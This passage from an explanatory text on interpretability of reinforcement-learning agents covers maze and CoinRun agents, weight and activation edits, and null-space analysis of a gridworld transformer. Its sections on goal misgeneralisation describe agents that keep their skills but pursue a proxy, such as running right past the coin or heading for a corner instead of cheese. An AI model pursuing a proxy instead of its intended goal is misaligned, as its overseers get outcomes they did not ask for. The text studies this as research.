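- Red diamond: 3.66, or 29% of the goal's value.

The model therefore predicts that this agent will go to a blue cross before a red diamond. Across all 298 agents, excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted the agent's preferred outcome 87.7% of the time when reaching neither object counted as an outcome, and 79.0% of the time when only the choice between the two objects counted. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7% on the same two measures. Ignoring the order of the stages barely reduced accuracy, so most of the benefit of using an agent's history comes from including which goals it trained on.

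These figures are for the same agents the researchers used to fit the model, although its error was almost the same on held-out training pipelines. A more serious limitation is that they trained each agent with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference, so some of the wrong predictions may be due to chance in training, which no model based only on an agent's training history could predict. The researchers also tested only one network design, in simple mazes.

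### Redirecting an agent by changing its activations

An agent's preference between objects shows which cue it follows, but not where the network represents that cue. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such a representation in a network with 3.5 million weights that steers a mouse to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right, so the corner was a good proxy for it. The researchers then placed the cheese elsewhere and examined about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so the network had learned something about both cues. Three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go for the cheese when it was nearby.

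A convolutional network stores its intermediate results in a stack of grids, called *channels*. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels with 32,768 activations in total. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, although they also carry other information.

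Changing a single activation could send the mouse to a different part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to a target. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step averages, so for a target ten steps away, the mouse would take the direct path about 1.3% of the time at 0.647 and 2.6% at 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest to reach.

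The researchers also tried to control each cue separately. They recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then often behaved as if the cheese were absent. They did a similar calculation for the corner, and adding the result drew the mouse more strongly towards it. However, adding the cheese activations did not make the mouse seek cheese more often, and subtracting the corner activations did not make it seek the corner less. Both edits that worked therefore favoured the corner over the cheese.

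The 11 channels may only record where the cheese is, while later layers determine whether the mouse goes there. The results of the edits fit this reading, because the mouse sometimes ignored an edited location just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* came closer to locating the corner proxy by examining a later layer of the same network. When channel 121 in that layer is strongly active, the mouse almost always goes up. This nearly always leads to the cheese when the cheese is in its usual area, but with the cheese elsewhere, the channel often becomes active when the way to the corner is up. Channel 73 does the same for going right. In a test with the cheese outside its usual area, the mouse went right in 98% of the mazes where channel 73 was strongly active, but right was the way to the corner in only 65% of those mazes.

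Channel 121 alone does not distinguish "the cheese is up" from "the corner is up", but the network as a whole does, because other channels carry the location of the cheese. The experimenter set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up seldom helps. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%, though in 3.5% it failed only after the change. This channel therefore carries part of the proxy, but many other channels also contribute to the decision.

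The choice of layer can also affect the conclusion, because a probe or visual inspection may find nothing in one layer when the information is in another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected two early layers of a maze network from the same family and found no channel that responded only to the cheese. They suggest that the network may have learned to ignore the cheese, or that deeper layers may identify it. The 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found support the second explanation.

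### Redirecting an agent by changing its weights

Another experiment tested both methods on an agent with about 5 million weights that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations with high accuracy. However, probes trained on the agent's observations did about as well, because the surroundings and inventory often make it clear what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

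Changing weights worked better. The experimenters trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transferred the changed weights to the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task.

The experimenters found those weights by retraining the agent for a goal they had already chosen, and a different goal required a different set, so this does not mean that the weights had stored the original goal. They concluded that the change probably strengthened immediate reactions, such as approaching a nearby cow, and they found no general mechanism that they could redirect to any goal. A designer who doesn't yet know which accidental cue an agent follows could not use this method to find it, because they would have no new reward to train on.

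## A CoinRun agent that was made blind to hazards

Editing an agent's weights can also remove a response. In 2020, researchers changed some of the weights in an agent trained to play CoinRun so that it partly stopped reacting to one chosen hazard, and then counted its deaths by cause. Because they knew which response they had weakened, they could check their account of the agent's features against its failures. CoinRun soon became a standard example of agents following an accidental cue.

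### The game and the agent

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun to test whether agents can play levels they have not trained on. The agent controls a character that runs and jumps through a level viewed from the side. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Buzzsaws, lava and moving enemies lie between them, and touching any of these ends the level. The level also ends when the character reaches the coin or after 1,000 time steps. Only the coin gives a reward. A program builds each level from a numerical seed, so researchers can generate as many levels as they need.

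Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. But Cobbe and colleagues drew both sets of levels from the same generator, which always put the coin at the far right. Their test can therefore detect whether an agent has memorised its training levels, but not whether it would run to the right even without a coin there.

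For the 2020 experiment, the researchers trained a convolutional network with PPO for about two billion time steps. The network had no memory and chose each action from a single 64 × 64 pixel image. Two small squares in the corner of the image showed the character's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey, so earlier frames weren't needed to work out how it was moving. The network produced a policy and a value estimate. The coin is the only source of reward and its reward is fixed, so the value is roughly the estimated probability of completing the level, reduced slightly for delay.

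### Finding a few features among 32 channels

The network had five convolutional layers. The researchers concentrated on the third, which has 32 channels, because they found it much harder to recognise game objects in the others. They reduced these channels to a few named features in three steps:

1. They calculated how much each activation in the layer contributed to the value estimate.
2. They looked for a small set of channel combinations that accounted for most of these contributions.
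3. They named each combination after the objects that activated it most strongly.

The first step is *attribution*. Let a be the layer's activations and F the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is F(a). A simple method multiplies each activation by the slope of F at that point, but this fails where F levels off. Suppose that, for a single activation, F(a) rises as 2a until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At a = 1 the slope is zero, so the method gives the activation no credit, even though it raised the value from 0 to 1.

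*Integrated gradients*, the method the researchers used, averages the slope along the straight path from zero to the actual activations:

attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ)(αa) dα

In the example, the slope is 2 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The average is 1, so the method attributes the whole rise to the activation. With many activations, the attributions add up to F(a) − F(0). An activation with a positive attribution raises the estimated chance of success, and one with a negative attribution lowers it. The same calculation works for the policy's outputs.

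For the second step, the researchers calculated attributions for a few thousand frames of play and arranged them in a table M, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* approximates such a table as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, M ≈ WH. Each row of H describes a feature as a mixture of channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. The method cannot handle negative attributions, so the researchers first put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the resulting features were close to single channels.

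To name a feature, the researchers collected the image patches where it was most active. For the four features in one display, these patches contained, respectively, buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and either the character or an enemy moving right. Another common method, which adjusts an image until it strongly activates part of a network, produced only clouds of colour.

### Hidden hazards and false detections

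The trained agent failed on about one level in 200. The researchers examined some of these failures frame by frame. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the character was in mid-air. The agent steered too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared it was too late to avoid it. In another, the platform the character was about to land on moved off the bottom of the screen.

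Both are cases of observation loss, like the pedestrian behind the van. A memory of earlier frames could have helped, since the obstacle or platform had only just gone out of view. Other failures had different causes. In one, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. Chance also contributed, because the agent draws each action at random from its policy. These hand-picked examples do not show how often hidden objects cause failures.

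They also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value estimate had implied, which is similar to checking the Pac-Man player's prediction errors. This led them to two false detections:

- The value rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall. The network's coin feature had responded to it.
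- The value fell from 94% to 85% for a single time step when the character, coloured grey-blue, crouched against a mottled background. The buzzsaw feature had responded to the character. There was also a real buzzsaw on the screen, but it had a smaller effect.

In each case the network gave two different objects similar features. The errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

### Removing a hazard from the weights

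Attribution identifies features that seem to matter, but it can be wrong even when it looks convincing. The researchers tested theirs by removing one feature from the network's calculations and checking whether the agent began to die from the corresponding hazard.

Let v be the list of 32 numbers that describes the buzzsaw feature as a mixture of channels. The following matrix removes the part of any activation list that points in the direction of v:

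P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Multiplying v by P gives zero, so P(a + tv) = Pa for any number t, where a is the list of activations that reaches the next layer at one position in the image. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input in two situations that differ only in how strongly the buzzsaw feature is active, so they lie on the same fibre.

The researchers made this change permanent by multiplying the next layer's 5 × 5 × 32 × 32 = 25,600 weights by P. The buzzsaw feature was close to a single channel, so the edit had roughly the same effect as zeroing the 800 weights that connect that channel to the next layer. In a second copy of the network, they removed the feature for enemies moving left. They then tested each network on 10,000 levels. The last row of the table gives results for the original network in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

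| Network | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right | Several causes or other | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.73% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% | 13.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% | 6.09% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 32.35% |

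Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other deaths. Removing the feature for enemies moving left made deaths from those enemies about 29 times as common. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose, perhaps because enemies can change direction between when the agent should react and when they collide.

These results are strong evidence that the researchers had named the features correctly, but the edited agent was only partly blind. If it had ignored buzzsaws completely, they should have killed it about as often as invisible buzzsaws killed the original agent. The edit increased buzzsaw deaths by only about 39% as much as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before it damaged the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting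 buzzsaws, just as the maze network tracked cheese outside the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues edited.

Because this agent's blind spot is known, the agent is a useful test case for methods of finding blind spots. An inspector could tell from its overall failure rate of 13% that something was wrong, but only the breakdown by cause would show that the problem was buzzsaws. That breakdown requires a list of hazards, and deaths from an unlisted hazard would be counted under "other".

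A linear probe on the third layer would not reveal the agent's blindness to buzzsaws. The edit changed only the weights after the third layer, so that layer's activations for any given frame are the same as before. A probe that detected buzzsaws in the original network would work equally well in the edited one, even though the later layers can no longer use the feature. An inspector would have to probe later layers too, or change the activations and measure the effect on the agent's actions.

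The edited agent also differs from one that never had the feature. When the Pac-Man player learned without a feature for traps, its ghost weight grew to account for part of the harm traps caused. The CoinRun researchers did not retrain their network after the edit, so its other weights did not adjust. An agent trained without the buzzsaw feature might have learned a proxy, such as slowing down wherever buzzsaws are common, and it would then have been harder to tell from its deaths what was missing.

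### Why readable features may need varied levels

The researchers could name the features of an agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels. When they trained another agent on only 100 levels, its features mostly responded to irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, which suggests it had memorised how many time steps remained.

This led them to propose the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network tends to develop features people can interpret if, and only if, its training is varied enough at the relevant level of detail. For example, CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the researchers found features for objects. But it has only a few visual patterns, and the features in the earliest layers seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours. They reasoned that without variety a network can succeed by memorising, so it doesn't need features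 that also work elsewhere. A feature must also be useful for the task, so they did not claim that variety is always enough.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two of the researchers then judged how many of each agent's features consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table gives averages over the two agents, and the last column also averages over the two judges.

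| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance did not reveal these differences. Both columns rise sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels. Below 1,000, more training levels made the agents better at new levels but did not make their features easier to interpret.

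The judgements were also subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one judge considered 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other only 8.75%. The judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers regarded the hypothesis as highly unproven.

If it is right, an agent's features would be hardest to interpret where something in its training never varies, like the coin's position in CoinRun. That is also where the agent is most likely to rely on an accidental cue, so gaps would be harder to find.

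### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end next to a wall. They then placed the coin at random in the test levels. The agents still avoided the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

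In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. The agent with the buzzsaw feature removed had the opposite problem, because it still headed the right way but died. Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments, including those with the maze agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese, as the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation.

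An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so its score should be compared with a baseline. In the *CoinRun* tests in Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved right and sometimes jumped, without using the image, got it in 55.50%. The difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

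A cleaner baseline is to test the same agent with the coin made invisible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) did this in a repeat of the experiment that used another training method, V-MPO, and a network with memory. Over 10 random seeds, the agents scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. Memory could not have prevented the failure, because the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. With a similar baseline, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than if it had been invisible, so the coin may have had a small effect on some agents.

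When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and randomizing more levels helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with the coin somewhere in the last 20% of every level learned to reach coins anywhere.

The size of this effect is surprising, because an agent loses very little reward by ignoring the coin in such training. Armstrong's standard agent still got the coin in about 59% of the randomised levels. If an agent that ignores the coin does the same, then with 2% of levels randomised it misses the coin in only about 0.8% of all training levels (0.02 × 0.41).

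### Trying to read the failure from the network

The agents' behaviour doesn't show whether they were following the direction "right", the wall at the end, or something else that occurs there. The 2020 researchers had already noticed that attribution has trouble with features that always appear together, as coins and long walls do at the end of every ordinary level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, or add nothing for the coin and 2 for the wall. All three networks would make the same predictions in training, but a coin on its own in the middle of a level would raise the value by 1, 3 or 0 points, respectively.

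In a 2021 online account of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues describe running the published 2020 network on levels with the coin moved. It ignored the coin, like their own agents, even though it had a feature that clearly responded to coins and raised its value estimate in ordinary levels. A feature can therefore have the right label and a sensible attribution in training without making the agent pursue the object it responds to.

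They then repeated the feature analysis on the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution, and instead of one coin feature they found several that responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

One of the researchers who had made the original network replied that it was certainly best described as heading for the end of the level. But he had several objections to the analysis of its features:

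- The altered levels came from a later version of CoinRun without the grey squares that show the character's speed. The network was therefore dealing with two changes at once.
- The analysis used the altered levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. The original coin feature might still have had some influence, but too little for the factorisation to select it. Choosing the features on ordinary levels first would have tested this.
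- A lower attribution for the coin could have two causes. Either the early layers respond less to a coin in an unusual place, or the later layers make less use of that response. The analysis did not separate them.
- Labels based on the strongest examples can mislead. One feature in the 2020 network had buzzsaws in all its examples, yet it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw.

The 2022 conference version by Langosco and colleagues omits this feature analysis and tests the network's outputs more directly. They compared the average value estimate for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Because these are averages, they could hide opposite effects in individual images.

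Their maps of which pixels influenced the value were less informative. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

To test whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the end wall, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the character reached the wall, where the coin had usually been in training. Someone who inspected only the value function would have predicted that the agent would stop there, but it ran through the wall in all 114 runs that reached it. The policy had learned to move right, even though the value function rated positions next to the wall most highly. PPO uses the value estimate to train the policy but not to choose actions during play, so the two can rely on different proxies.

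### Later work on CoinRun

These early experiments used small networks in a simple game. Later work has confirmed the behaviour more firmly than any account of what happens inside the networks. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict CoinRun's reward rather than play the game. The networks had low error on ordinary test data but predicted rewards badly in unfamiliar situations. Filan took a pair of frames with a high reward and adjusted their pixels to raise the prediction. After 128 adjustments, the frames looked almost entirely like random pixels, and the predicted reward was 1,401, compared with the reward of 10 that the coin gives in the version Langosco and colleagues used. Interpretability tools helped to show that the networks represented the relevant features poorly, but did not make clear what the networks were calculating instead.

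Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent's goal without using any rewards from the altered levels. Their program explored 50 of these levels and produced two possible reward functions, in effect "reach the coin" and "reach the end". After a person chose the first, the agent trained on it and got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. Without a human choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues work partly for the company that owns the method, and their paper does not disclose the algorithm, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

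The effect of randomising a few levels now has some theory behind it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a proxy that agrees with the intended goal in all but a share α of the training levels. They scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. The argument is short:

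1. A policy that follows the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the levels where the proxy and the goal agree.
2. In the other levels, it loses at most 1.
3. Its average loss is therefore at most α, so if α is no larger than ε, training may stop there.

This shows that ordinary training can, but won't necessarily, leave an agent following the proxy. In CoinRun, randomising 2% of the training levels helped even though ignoring the coin would have lost the agent little reward.

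Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, which is how far the agent's expected reward in a level falls short of the best achievable there. A second program searches for levels where the agent's regret is high. If the agent can observe everything about its level, an ideal policy has no regret anywhere, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the ideal loses at most ε of expected reward in any level, including rare ones. In gridworlds, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly chosen levels, but they did not always prevent it.

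The guarantee holds only for levels the second program can produce, and only if the reward is correct in them. The original CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so even a perfect search through its levels would find none where running right is a mistake.

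## A gridworld transformer and what its weights reveal

Researchers made the CoinRun agent partly blind to buzzsaws by changing its weights to cancel one direction in its activations. Training can also produce weights that cancel the difference between two inputs. Anyone with the weights can check for this by calculation, without running the agent.

### When a layer merges two inputs

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a table of weights W. It usually then adds some constants, which are the same for every input. Two inputs x and x′ therefore become identical exactly when Wx = Wx′, or

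W(x − x′) = 0

The differences that W turns into zero make up its *null space*.

Suppose a layer receives three numbers, which record whether a square contains a key, a ball or a wall. The first row of its weight matrix is (1, 1, 0), so the first output adds the key and ball inputs. The second row is (0, 0, 1), so the second output copies the wall input.

| Input | x | Wx |
|---|---|---|
| Key here | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
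| Ball here | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Wall here | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The difference between the key and the ball is (1, −1, 0), which W turns into (0, 0). The difference between the key and the wall is (1, 0, −1), which becomes (1, −1), so the layer keeps that distinction.

An encoder can't recover what the sensors have lost. In the same way, a later layer can't separate the key from the ball once an earlier layer has merged them, unless the input reaches the later layer by another route. Many networks have connections that skip a layer, so the test has to cover every route.

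Later layers can still merge inputs that the first layer keeps apart. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the first layer gives −1 for one input and −3 for another, both become 0 after ReLU. Passing the test at the first layer therefore doesn't show that the whole network keeps two inputs apart.

Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, extended the idea of a null space to whole networks. They looked for changes that can be added to any input, in any amount, without affecting the output. According to the summary in Bradshaw's *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (2026), for a ReLU network these are the changes in the null space of the first weight matrix. In special cases, later weights cancel further differences exactly. Li and Short used such changes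 to disguise images. A person sees one picture, but the network classifies the image as something else, because the part the person notices has no effect on the network.

### Exact and near mergers

Exact mergers are unusual in trained networks. The weights start as random real numbers, so two columns of W have essentially no chance of being identical. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a stronger result. With probability one, a standard transformer language model gives every prompt a different final representation, and training does not change this. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same representation. One exception they construct by hand is a model in which two vocabulary items have the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents an item. The key and ball columns of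 W are identical in the same way.

In practice, the weights usually show how close two inputs come to merging. If the ball's weight in the first row were 1.01 instead of 1, the key would give (1, 0) and the ball (1.01, 0). They would be 0.01 apart, while the key and the wall would be about 1.41 apart. If training rewarded the distinction, a later layer could still separate the key from the ball by subtracting 1 from the first output and multiplying by 100, which gives 0 for the key and 1 for the ball.

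### Superposition

A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features share neurons, which is called *superposition*. DuPlessie explains in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* that each feature then corresponds to a combination of neurons, and that these combinations overlap. The features can therefore interfere with each other. Superposition is most common when each feature is absent from most inputs, because interference then rarely matters.

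For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To read the first feature, a later layer measures how far the activations point along the first arrow. The result is 1 when only the first feature is present and −0.5 when only the second or only the third is. If all three are present, the arrows add up to zero, so the network cannot distinguish this input from one with none of them. If only the second and third are present, their arrows add up to the exact opposite of the first.

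The null-space test finds the merger because the weights map the difference (1, 1, 1) to zero. More generally, a layer that represents n features with m numbers, where n is larger than m, has a null space of at least n − m dimensions. The merged combinations do no harm if they never occur, but a person who knows where the arrows point can construct one.

### A model that matches keys and balls

In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Jay Bailey did this with a small transformer that plays a memory game. The player starts next to a key or a ball, which Bloom calls the instruction. It then walks along a corridor to a junction with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and has to go to the object that matches the instruction. The game has only four variations, because there are two possible instructions and two arrangements of the targets. Changing either the instruction or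 the arrangement reverses the correct turn.

The best route is four steps forward, a left or right turn, and another step forward. The player passes the instruction only at the start of this route, so it has to remember the instruction until it reaches the junction.

MemoryDT is a *decision transformer*, which learns from recordings of another agent instead of by playing. It predicts the next action from past observations, past actions and a number that specifies how much reward the run should earn. In the tests, Bloom set this number either to 0.892, the most a player can earn, or to 0, the reward for a failed run. According to Bloom's earlier account of the model, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, the training data consist of 24,000 runs by an agent trained with PPO. In two thirds of these runs, Bloom made the agent's choices much more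 random so that the recordings would also contain mistakes and recoveries.

The player sees a seven-by-seven grid of squares, each described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as "there is a key here" or "something here is green", for a total of 980 facts. The model has an embedding of 256 numbers for each fact, and represents an observation as the sum of the embeddings of the facts that are true. Every observation passes through this step, which is equivalent to computing Wx, where x lists the 980 facts as ones and zeros and W is a weight matrix with 256 rows and 980 columns.

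By the counting rule above, the null space of W has at least 980 − 256 = 724 dimensions. We can infer very little about the model from this alone, because nearly all of those directions describe impossible changes, such as adding 0.3 of a key and removing 1.7 walls. Real observations differ by whole facts, whose effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly under learned weights.

### Finding the instruction in the embeddings

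Bloom instead compared the embeddings with each other using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. A key and a ball in the same square often had nearly opposite embeddings, probably because a square never contains both. Other embeddings formed clusters, which Bloom could explain only after working out what the player could see from each position. For instance, keys at several places in the view clustered together because each was the instruction seen from a different point on the route.

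Bloom looked for what these embeddings had in common using *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction, which Bloom called the instruction feature, accounted for about 60% of the variation among the instruction embeddings and separated keys from balls wherever they stood. The second brought the total to 85% but had no clear interpretation. The same method found two directions for the arrangement of the targets, one for the view from the start of the corridor and one for the view from the end.

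The model had no single input for "the instruction is a key", so it learned to compute this from the embeddings for keys and balls in many squares. Each embedding contributed a different amount to the instruction feature, and the result is close to a weighted count of keys minus balls. This count was a good proxy in training because only one object at a time could be the instruction.

### Predicting what would confuse the model

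If the model relies on this count, extra objects should be able to outvote the real instruction. Suppose that a key in the usual place contributes +1 to the instruction feature, a ball there contributes −1, and a ball in either of two other squares contributes −0.9. These numbers are invented, but they show how the prediction works:

- Key alone: +1.
- Key and one extra ball: 1 − 0.9 = +0.1.
- Key and two extra balls: 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8.
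- Ball alone: −1.

The third observation should therefore have nearly the same effect as the fourth, even though the instruction is still a key. Bloom chose two squares where an instruction can appear in the view at other points in a run, and added the embedding of the opposite object there in the first observation. The rest of the run stayed the same up to the junction, where the model has to choose which way to turn.

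Bloom measured how far the model's preference between left and right moved, as a share of the movement caused by really swapping the instruction:

effect = (preference with decoys − original preference) / (preference after a real swap − original preference)

An effect of 0 means the decoys changed nothing, and 1 means they worked as well as a real swap. Bloom tested all four variations of the game at both reward settings. With two decoys, most effects were between 0.80 and 0.90, and the largest was 0.92. In the invented example, the effect would be 0.9 if the preference changed in proportion to the instruction feature.

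The effect of a single decoy was less predictable. In roughly half the cases, it was about half the full effect of both decoys together, as simple addition would suggest, but in some others it was almost zero. In one case, a key in the first square produced 0.43 of the full effect, while a key in the second produced 0.03.

The decoys also changed the instruction feature less than a real swap did, which may explain why the effects fell short of 1. When Bloom changed the feature directly in the model's activations, without adding any objects, the model's preference changed in much the same way. Reversing the feature often reversed the preferred turn, but not for one arrangement of the targets at the high reward setting.

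Bloom then tried the same decoys on MemoryDT-GatedMLP, a variant of the model trained on the same data. They worked even better, and in some cases had more effect than a real swap. This suggests that the weakness comes from the game and the training data rather than a quirk of one set of weights. However, the two models had similar designs, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of networks.

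These results are good evidence that the embeddings revealed something the model uses, because Bloom predicted which objects would confuse it before testing them. They don't show how often the model would fail in use, because Bloom measured the size of the change in preference rather than the share of runs that end at the wrong target, and because an observation with three instruction objects never occurs in the game. Bloom also didn't test decoys that should have had no effect, which makes it harder to rule out that any strange object would shift the model's preference. The direct changes to the instruction feature partly make up for this.

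*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition explains why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network. This explanation usually involves unrelated features that happen to share neurons, whereas the overlapping embeddings in MemoryDT were closely related. The overlap lets the model recognise a key as the instruction from several positions, but it also lets extra objects imitate a different instruction. Bloom points out that resisting the decoys would require a more complicated mechanism, which would probably be harder to understand.

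### Which merged differences matter

The weights do not show which of the differences the model merges can occur, or which call for a different action. Bloom needed to know the rules of the game and the possible views to make sense of the clusters. Similarly, someone inspecting the Pac-Man player's weights could not tell from them whether its maze had contained traps.

Even the individual weights have no fixed meaning. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes how to rotate a network's internal representation and adjust the next layer to undo the rotation. This can change every number in both layers without changing the function the network computes. The null-space test still works after a rotation Q, because a rotation never turns a non-zero vector into zero, so QW(x − x′) = 0 exactly when W(x − x′) = 0. An inspector can therefore identify a merger reliably,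 but should not expect a particular weight to represent keys.

Merging is also unavoidable. Bradshaw uses a counting argument that holds for any smooth function. If a network turns n continuous inputs into a single number, such as a value estimate, then through almost any input there is a surface of n − 1 dimensions on which that number stays the same. Most of the input changes along this surface may be ones the network ought to ignore.

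Image classifiers can confidently assign a label to images far outside what a person would accept. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured the number of directions in which the resulting images varied. For small images made up of 3,072 numbers, they found about 3,060 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Many of these "cats" still looked like noise. The same classifier labelled 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the problem.

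Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 classifiers and found that those whose sampled images varied in fewer directions were harder to fool with small changes. Yet even the most robust ones accepted a far wider range of images than people would. The measure counts directions of variation, so a high count doesn't mean that the classifier calls almost every image a cat.

The differences a network ignores also depend on the stage at which they are measured. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched for images that differ as much as possible at a chosen stage of a network while leaving one unit's response unchanged. Differences at the pixel stage mainly affected brightness and contrast, those in the middle layers texture and colour, and those in late layers properties such as viewpoint or the number of objects. Ignoring viewpoint is useful for recognising an object but could be dangerous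 for a robot that has to grasp it.

### Dividing the weights into mechanisms

Bloom's method works on the first layer of a small model whose inputs already have names. Newer work tries to divide the weights of larger networks into parts that a person can understand one at a time. In *parameter decomposition*, each part has the form UVᵀ, where V is the pattern that it reads from the layer's input and U is the pattern that it writes to the output. The small W above divides into two such parts:

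- One reads (1, 1, 0), "key or ball", and writes to the first output.
- The other reads (0, 0, 1), "wall", and writes to the second output.

The merger is visible in the first part, which gives keys and balls the same weight.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for decomposing a network's weights into parts. The parts must add up to the original weights, each part should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few parts as possible. Removing any combination of the parts that an input doesn't need must also leave the output unchanged. A second network learns which parts each input needs.

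The first requirement makes this approach better at showing what a layer lacks. If the parts add up exactly to W, and none of them responds to the difference between a key and a ball, then W doesn't respond to it either. A method that describes only some of the network's activity cannot support that conclusion.

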